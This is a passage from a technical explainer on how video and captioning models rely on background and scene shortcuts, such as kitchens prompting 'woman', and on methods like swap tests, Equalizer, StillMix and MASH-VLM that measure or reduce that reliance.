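The person-only network never received the background, so its background error (2.09%) is about what guessing among 50 labels would give, and its person accuracy on swapped clips (23.34%) is almost the same as its ordinary accuracy (23.46%). Withholding the background reduced its accuracy on normal videos by more than half.

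Using two branches or a learned weighting improved every score slightly, but the gains are small enough that the experiments need repeating. On *Mimetics*, the score rose from 6.87% to 8.28%, a difference of ten clips. Zhou and colleagues report one score per network, without the spread over several training runs, and say they haven't checked whether the remedies work for other classifiers.

Augmentation had a larger effect. With stacked branches, it cut background error from 19.80% to 8.57%, though ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The training clips and the swap test both contain pasted people, so the network may partly have learned to detect pasted outlines. The gains on *Mimetics* suggest that this doesn't fully explain the improvement.

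With learned weighting, augmentation seems to have reduced reliance on the background too much. The scores are almost identical to those of the person-only network, as they would be if $\alpha$ had moved close to 1 and effectively removed the background's contribution.

For a video language model, they tried changing only the question. GPT-4o mini, with five options, gave these results:

| Prompt | Person's action | Background's action |
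|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 39.14% | 51.40% |
| "A video of a human…" before each option | 33.93% | 46.65% |
| Focus on the person, ignore the scene | 40.92% | 46.99% |
| Look at the background, not the person | 35.82% | 52.95% |
| Best of 20 prompts written by GPT-4.1 | 46.70% | 41.55% |

The prompt about focusing on the person lowered background error by 4.41 points. The paper gives 4.75, but that figure belongs to the "video of a human" wording. That wording also lowered person accuracy, so it mostly moved answers to the three unrelated options and is hardly a remedy.

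For the last row, GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts one at a time, receiving each prompt's scores on a quarter of the clips before writing the next. The table gives scores on the other three quarters. The best prompt was an instruction to ignore where the video takes place and consider only the person's movements. But scores didn't improve steadily across attempts, and prompts with nearly the same meaning differed by six points in person accuracy, so some of the best prompt's advantage may be luck. Even with that prompt, the model chose the background's action in two clips out of five.

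### Tests from 2026 on unedited video

More recent benchmarks keep the background and remove the action. For *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected real YouTube clips in which everything suggests an action that nobody performs, such as a person near a piano who isn't playing, or players on a basketball court who don't dunk. They tested about 20 video language models on 3,549 of these clips and on 675 clips where the action does occur. Each question had 11 options, including "None".

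VideoLLaMA3-7B did best on the clips without the action, scoring 51.5%, compared with its 96.0% on clips with the action. Most of the other models scored between 20% and 35%. Size helped more here than in the swap test. Qwen2.5-VL scored 19.8% with 3 billion parameters and 45.7% with 72 billion. Reasoning before answering raised Ovis2.5-9B from 34.1% to 40.4%, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored lower than the ordinary version, at 20.9% compared with 29.6%.

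These clips have no seams, but a model could fail the test without paying any attention to the background. If it never chose "None", it would fail on every clip without the action and lose nothing on the others. Abdullah and colleagues mention that such models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. A swap test includes the person's real action among the options, so a model doesn't have to reject them all. Most of the models tested are fairly small and open, so the results may not hold for the largest systems of 2026.

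*MoHallBench* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly by taking both clips from the same source video, so the person, objects and background are nearly identical and only the movement differs. In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use generated video to make 1,000 pairs with similar backgrounds and different foreground events, and report that current models still have difficulty with them.

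Captions are harder to score than multiple-choice answers. In *Beyond Scene Shortcuts*, Zhu, Huang and Zhao (2026) trained video language models on more detailed captions, which were meant to help. The trained models described the setting accurately but then invented an action to go with it.

### A swap test for the kitchen

HAT and the benchmarks from 2026 test actions, but the same idea would work for "A woman is…". We need men and women, each in kitchens and in other rooms. The three rival explanations (the model misread the person, relied on the pots and pans, or used a stock opening) then lead to different results. The table gives invented percentages of captions that begin with "A woman":

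| How the model chooses the word | Woman, kitchen | Woman, other room | Man, kitchen | Man, other room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the person, with some misreadings | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| From the pots and pans | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Stock opening | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| From the person and the kitchen together | 100% | 80% | 100% | 20% |

The most useful comparison is between the same man in a kitchen and in another room. If the model writes "woman" more often when he is in the kitchen, the background is affecting its choice of word. If nothing changes, we compare how often it writes "woman" for men and for women. A large difference means the model relies on the person and sometimes misidentifies them, while no difference means "woman" is part of a stock opening it uses regardless of who is shown.

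The last row is the ideal combination from the earlier kitchen arithmetic, with women making up 90% of the people in training kitchens and half of those in other rooms. The kitchen changes the word for most men but few women, so a test with only women would make the effect look small. Recording the probabilities of "woman" and "man" is also useful, since the room might shift them without changing the word.

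It would be best to film the same people in both rooms instead of pasting. They should wear the same clothes, stand at the same distance from the camera, and do something that fits either room, such as stirring a bucket. Otherwise, something other than the background could explain a change in the model's output. For example, if people at a stove have their backs to the camera, the model may misidentify them more often in kitchens even if the pans don't affect its output. For a captioning model that also receives a topic label, like the one from Saenko's group, the label has to stay the same, because the word "cooking" alone could produce "A woman".

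If the kitchen does matter, a second round could add pans to the workshop and remove them from the kitchen, to separate the effect of the pans from that of the tiles and stove.

The test doesn't need to be very large. Suppose we film 50 men, and in the kitchen the caption changes from "man" to "woman" for 12 of them and from "woman" to "man" for 2. If the room made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1.3% of the time.

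Rendered video is a cheaper alternative. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) placed animated people in a park, a plaza and a stadium, keeping their movement identical while the scene changed. The autumn park consistently pushed classifiers towards a few labels, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. The paper then gave each action the background on which the classifiers were most reliable before varying anything else. That step would not suit the kitchen test, which is meant to measure the background's effect.

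### What a heatmap adds

A swap test measures how often a classifier's answer changes when the background does. A heatmap has to be converted into a number first, and that number can mislead. Chung and colleagues ran the pointing game with Grad-CAM on one classifier, with the person as the target. Across actions, the pointing game score had a correlation of 0.90 with the person's size in the frame, so it mostly measured size. Person accuracy in the swap test had a correlation of 0.41 with size.

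But a swap test replaces the whole background at once. CLIP's 89.09% for weather forecasts could come from the map, the logo or the studio lighting, and a heatmap might narrow this down. A heatmap also works on a single clip, without any editing.

Swapping the background can also show shortcuts that travel with the person. The classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hair. If we had pasted a male nurse into other rooms, his face would have stayed the same, and the classifier might have wrongly labeled him "doctor" in every room. Action classifiers have the same problem, since a swimsuit suggests swimming even without movement. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) therefore also tests classifiers on videos with conflicting cues in the foreground.

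Weinzaepfel and Rogez used both class activation maps and tests on mimed actions. Their maps for "playing guitar" and "archery" were hottest on the guitar and the bow, and those for "brushing teeth" and "smoking" were hottest on the hands and face. The maps cover only a few clips, but they fit the results on mimes, where the ordinary network did worse on actions that normally involve a large object.

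## Training a model to rely on the person

Once a swap test has confirmed that pans make the model write "woman" instead of "man", the model needs to be changed. Hendricks and colleagues trained their photo-captioning model, Equalizer, by adding two penalties to ordinary training. Both apply only where the human-written caption uses "man" or "woman".

### How Equalizer works

Hendricks and colleagues take a photo $I$ and fill the person's outline with the photo's average colour to make a second photo, $I'$. With the person hidden, neither word should be more probable than the other, so the penalty is the gap between them:

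$$L_{AC} = \left| p(\text{woman} \mid I') - p(\text{man} \mid I') \right|.$$

This is called the appearance confusion loss. In the invented clip from the section on masking, "woman" had a probability of 0.85 when only the pans were visible. If "man" had 0.05, the loss would be 0.80, and training would push the two probabilities closer together. The model still trains as usual on the other words in the caption using $I'$, so it can learn the word "stove" from a stove.

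A model could satisfy this loss by giving both words the same probability in every photo, even with the person in full view. The confident loss discourages that. When the human wrote "woman", it is

$$L_{Con} = \frac{p(\text{man} \mid I)}{p(\text{woman} \mid I) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The two words swap places when the human wrote "man". If the model gives "man" 0.2, "woman" 0.5 and "person" 0.3, the loss is about 0.4. It would also be about 0.4 with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.93, so this penalty leaves the model free to write "person". The total is

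$$L = L_{CE} + 10\,L_{AC} + L_{Con},$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss.

The training photos came from COCO and had about three men for every woman. Hendricks and colleagues compared Equalizer with the same captioning model trained in three other ways: without changes, with photos of women repeated until there were as many as photos of men, and with ten times the usual penalty for errors on gender words. In this table, error is the share of captions with the wrong gender word, and "person" never counts as wrong. The last two columns give the share of heatmaps whose hottest point was on the person, measured on the test set with equal numbers of men and women.

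| | Error, usual mix | Error, equal numbers | Grad-CAM on person | Masking map on person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.83% | 19.30% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Women's photos repeated | 12.85% | 18.30% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| Heavier penalty on gender words | 13.56% | 16.30% | 39.9% | 49.8% |
| Confident loss only | 7.57% | 10.10% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Equalizer | 7.02% | 8.10% | 47.5% | 53.7% |
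| Random point | – | – | 21.0% | 21.3% |

Equalizer did better than all three methods it was compared with. On the balanced photos, the ordinary model wrote about 50 captions about women for every 100 about men, while Equalizer wrote about 87.

Part of the lower error comes from caution:

| | Right word | Wrong word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary training | 46.28% | 34.11% | 19.61% |
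| Women, Equalizer | 57.38% | 12.99% | 29.63% |
| Men, ordinary training | 75.05% | 4.23% | 20.72% |
| Men, Equalizer | 59.02% | 4.61% | 36.37% |

Caution can't explain all of the improvement. Among captions that contain a gender word, accuracy rose from 58% to 82% for women and fell from 95% to 93% for men.

Training did not use the heatmaps, so they are a fairly independent check. The heatmaps improved by about ten points, but the hottest point still missed the person in about half of the photos. Grad-CAM's grid was only 8 × 8, which may explain some of the misses on small figures.

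In one of the paper's figures, every model captioned a photo of a kitchen "A man standing in a kitchen preparing food", but according to Hendricks and colleagues, only Equalizer's heatmap for "man" highlighted the person. This example is close to the case Saenko described, but it differs because it is a still photo with a correct caption.

In a supplement, Hendricks and colleagues report that the test photos with kitchens had 0.946 women for every man. The ordinary model's captions had 0.586, and Equalizer's had 1.0. So the ordinary model mentioned too few women in kitchens, the reverse of the story about the pots and pans. This is probably because men outnumber women three to one in the training photos, which makes "man" the default word nearly everywhere. The kitchen may still have raised the probability of "woman", but not by enough to overcome that default.

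### Where Equalizer fell short

Equalizer's error was higher than the ordinary model's for some objects. It rose from 7.2% to 11.3% for baseball and from 7.3% to 8.1% for snowboards, which gave the paper its title. For umbrellas the error fell, but the ratio of women to men in the captions was further from the true ratio.

When Hendricks and colleagues hid the people in the test photos, Equalizer still wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman". This ratio may exaggerate the remaining bias, because if Equalizer gave "man" a probability of 0.41 and "woman" 0.40 in every photo, it would write "man" every time.

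It is also unclear how much less the model used the background after training. The confident loss, which involves no masking, produced most of the reduction in error by itself. The appearance confusion loss alone gave an error of 12.38% in one version of the paper and 9.62% in the other, compared with 12.83% for ordinary training.

The confusion loss has a possible loophole. A photo with a person-shaped patch of flat colour is easy to recognise, so a model could learn to give "man" and "woman" equal probabilities whenever it detects such a patch, and still use the pans in ordinary photos. Equalizer's better heatmaps are some evidence against this, but a swap test with intact people would be stronger evidence.

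Equalizer's losses also don't apply to the rest of the caption, which would explain why Hirota and colleagues still found amplified gender bias there.

### Making an action classifier ignore the scene

*Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (Choi, Gao and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar pair of losses to video, to train a network whose features are useful for recognising actions but not places.

During training, a small scene classifier tries to identify the place from the network's features. Another network, already trained on photos of 365 kinds of place, supplies the scene labels. If $L_{Adv}$ is the scene classifier's loss, the feature network minimises

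$$L = L_{CE} - \lambda L_{Adv},$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. The minus sign means that the feature network improves its own score by making the scene classifier worse, while the scene classifier keeps trying to get better.

Their other loss uses clips in which a box of average colour covers every person. If $q_k$ is the probability of action $k$ for such a clip, training maximises the entropy

$$L_{Ent} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k.$$

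With two possible actions, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33, while equal probabilities give 0.69. Training favors higher entropy when no person is visible, so it pushes the network away from predicting "swimming" when it sees an empty pool.

The scene classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%, where guessing would get 0.3%. Because the network learned to defeat this particular classifier, training a new one on the finished features would be a harder test of whether scene information remains.

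Choi and colleagues judged the method mainly by transfer. They trained a network on 200 Kinetics actions, with and without the two losses, then trained it further on other tasks. The last two rows give average precision, which scores both locating and naming actions.

| Target | Without the losses | With the losses |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 (everyday actions) | 53.6 | 56.7 |
| UCF101 (mostly sports) | 83.5 | 84.5 |
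| Diving48 (types of dive) | 18.0 | 20.5 |
| THUMOS-14 (when an action happens) | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| JHMDB (where an action happens) | 32.5 | 34.5 |

The gain was smallest on UCF101, where scenes are so informative that a classifier using only scene features scored 59.7% on 101 actions. In Diving48, the scenes are all alike, so they can't help the classifier. Across seven splits of the first three datasets, the relative gain had a correlation of −0.896 with how informative the scenes were. The seven results aren't independent because they come from only three datasets, but the pattern makes sense, since a model loses little by ignoring scenes that didn't help it.

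The published heatmaps moved from the surroundings to the actors in a handful of clips. Choi and colleagues note that their networks were weak by the standards of the time and that their work dealt only with scenes, leaving objects and people's appearance for later.

### Static cues on the person

Removing the background leaves cues on the person, such as a swimsuit, untouched. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* measures such cues with two sets of edited videos. In the first set, the moving person appears on an unrelated background, and a good classifier should still recognise the action. In the second, each video is a single frozen frame from a video in the first set, so any correct answer must come from how the person or their equipment looks, and a classifier that relies on movement should do badly.

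A third test adds a motionless cut-out of somebody doing a different action, and counts an answer as correct if it names the moving person's action. These are average accuracies over three training runs of a video transformer on HMDB51:

| Training | Unedited videos | Moving person, new background | Frozen person, new background | Conflicting cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.92% | 43.93% | 20.46% | 36.58% |
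| Scene and mask losses from 2019 | 74.66% | 40.02% | 20.22% | 34.87% |
| FAME | 73.79% | 51.40% | 26.92% | 39.61% |
| StillMix | 74.82% | 51.81% | 13.39% | 47.38% |

The losses from Choi and colleagues didn't help here. FAME, which cuts out the moving regions and pastes them onto other backgrounds, improved accuracy on new backgrounds by 7.5 points. But it also raised accuracy on clips where the person is frozen by 6.5 points, so some of the improvement seems to come from relying more on clothes and equipment.

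StillMix, the paper's own method, needs no outline of the person. An image network first learns to guess the action from single frames. The frames on which it is most confident, such as a swimmer in a pool, go into a bank. During training, the software blends one of these frames $z$ into every frame of an unrelated clip $x$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1 - \lambda) z.$$

The clip keeps its original label, so if a faint image of a swimming pool appears over clips of chess, running and cooking, the pool stops being a good predictor of "swimming".

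The tests are somewhat biased towards StillMix, because frozen frames and motionless cut-outs resemble the still images it trains the classifier to ignore. On real videos of actions in rare scenes, its advantage over ordinary training was smaller (62.49% against 60.17%) in a single run on Kinetics-400.

StillMix would be a poor remedy for the kitchen captions because a still view of the person is the proper evidence for "woman", and movement is mostly irrelevant. Before choosing a method, we have to decide which aspect of the person the label describes.

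Objects can mislead a classifier about verbs in a similar way. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on videos in which each verb nearly always came with one particular object. On new combinations of verbs and objects, it recognised the objects well but did worse than random guessing on the verbs. To counter this, they paste a still object from one video over the moving part of another, which creates combinations missing from the data. They also penalise the network if its verb features stay similar when the order of the frames changes. They report better accuracy on unseen combinations in two datasets.

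### Video language models

*MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) changes a language model's architecture rather than its training data. The model receives one group of tokens (small units of input) summarising the layout of the scene and another summarising changes over time. These groups ordinarily mix inside the language model, but MASH-VLM blocks direct exchange between them and renumbers their positions so that neither group is closer to the words of the question.

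They tested it on 719 videos of actions in unusual places, such as kicking a ball on a basketball court, and 601 videos of empty scenes. Each item has two yes/no questions, and a model scores only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. The strongest competing models were VideoChat2 and ST-LLM.

| | VideoChat2 | ST-LLM | MASH-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty scene, questions about the action | 30.78% | 24.79% | 54.91% |
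| Odd place, questions about the action | 42.00% | 44.37% | 38.39% |
| Odd place, questions about the scene | 51.04% | 36.30% | 80.25% |
| Average | 41.27% | 35.15% | 57.85% |

MASH-VLM had the best average but did worse than both rival models at recognising actions in unusual places, the test most like a man in a kitchen. Its higher average came from recognising places and from not falsely reporting actions in empty ones. When Bae and colleagues added the two changes one at a time, blocking the exchange raised the average from 42.10% to 45.36%, and the renumbering accounted for the rest of the gain.

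Work from 2026 mostly returns to changing the training data. Zhu and colleagues insert an action clip at a random point among unrelated background clips and train the model to produce the caption for the action alone. The model has to find the right segment, but this addresses only part of the problem because the action clip keeps its own scenery. A kitchen in the clip, for example, is still a good clue to "cooking".

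Two other methods compare videos that share a scene. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pairs each training video with a reversed or mirrored copy and trains the model on both together. A clip of somebody opening a drawer has the same background when played backwards, so the model can't use the background to tell which answer goes with which version. The model also improved on videos with reordered segments, which were not included in training. *CounterVid* (2026) generates a video with nearly the same scene but a different action, then trains the model to prefer the video that matches a given answer.

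Reversing a clip of a man cooking would not teach a model to rely on the person for the word "man". Generated pairs might, if they showed a man and a woman doing the same thing in the same kitchen.

### Penalising heat in the wrong place

If a heatmap shows that the model relied on the pans, it is tempting to train the model until the heat moves. A simple version of this adds a penalty for heat outside the person:

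$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} (1 - B_{ij})\, E_{ij}^2,$$

where $E_{ij}$ is the heat at a pixel, $B_{ij}$ is 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hendricks and colleagues mention a 2017 method by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez that compares a model's explanations with correct ones during training. They chose not to do this, because explaining visual decisions is itself an unsolved problem, and used heatmaps only to check the finished model.

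The penalty is appealing because masks of the person are easy to produce and the loss acts on the original photo, so the model never has to process strange grey patches. But training reduces whatever the formula measures, and a heatmap measures reliance only imperfectly.

Suppose the heat is a plain gradient and the score for "woman" is

$$y = 4 \times \min(\text{metal}, 1).$$

In a clip with a metal value of 3, a small change in the metal doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Removing the pans would still lower the score by 4. Training could therefore produce a clean heatmap by making the response to pans flat without weakening it.

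A Grad-CAM heatmap could place all its heat on the man even when the caption depends on the kitchen. Late-layer features draw on a wide area, so the network could carry evidence from the kitchen to the man's position and use it there.

Zhu and colleagues took a related risk in their second training stage, which rewards the model for strong and even attention to "action-relevant" parts of the video. A frozen copy of the model chooses these parts by processing the correct caption and selecting the quarter of the visual tokens that receive the most attention. If the copy attends to the pans, the reward strengthens attention to the pans. The splicing in the first stage should make this less likely, but the reward itself does not distinguish the cook from the stove. Together, both stages and the new training data raised average accuracy on a benchmark of fine movements by 3.01 points.

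A heatmap that was part of training is no longer good evidence that the training worked. The model needs a test that training didn't optimise for, preferably a swap test made with different editing software.

### What should the model learn instead?

Rebalancing the data deals with the cause. It worked for the doctor and nurse classifier without any change to the network. But in the Equalizer experiments, repeating photos of women hardly changed the error, perhaps because it equalised only the total numbers of women and men. Hendricks and colleagues consider it infeasible to balance every combination, such as women with umbrellas. They cite a case in which white and black people appeared about equally often in "basketball" photos, yet models used the presence of a black person to predict the label. This may be because white people were far more common in the rest of the dataset.

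This objection is weaker when there is only one known shortcut to fix. We could balance the kitchens now and deal with the umbrellas later. That would require new videos of men, though, because the model may memorise the same ten men if it sees each of them nine times.

Removing the cue gives a stronger guarantee, since a model can't rely on pans it never receives. For gender words, this might reduce accuracy only slightly. Meister and colleagues considered it infeasible to remove every gender cue from a dataset, but removing only the background barely affected their gender classifier for COCO. For actions, however, Zhou and colleagues found that losing useful context lowers accuracy sharply.

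That drawback is the best argument for keeping context where it helps. A captioning model should be able to use the pan to predict "cooking" but ignore it when predicting "woman". Equalizer's losses roughly do this, because they target two words. But somebody has to list the words and the acceptable evidence in advance, so unsuspected shortcuts remain. Making the list also takes judgement. Equalizer's masks treat everything on the person as fair evidence, including a dress, and Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit every application.

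The remaining option is for the model to write "person". The caption writers judged gender only by appearance, and Hendricks and colleagues found that they wrote "man" even for snowboarders whose gender wasn't visible. If the caption's label is itself a guess, a model that writes "person" loses little and avoids insulting anyone.

Hendricks and colleagues object to banning gendered words because these make up more than half of the words for people in COCO's captions. A model that never used them would make no gender errors, but it wouldn't describe photos as people do. A ban could also hide a shortcut without removing it. If a model links kitchens with women, that link may still affect its other words.

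Equalizer compromises by writing "person" when the evidence is weak. It came closest to human usage when a photo counted as "man" or "woman" only if at least three of its five captions mentioned gender. When one mention was enough, the model with the heavier penalty on gender words did better. Writing "person" when the evidence is weak seems sensible for the kitchen videos, provided somebody checks how often men and women each get the neutral word. Equalizer used neutral words for 36% of the men and 30% of the women. If the gap were much wider, "person" would in practice mean a man, and the captions would mention gender only for the women in the kitchen.
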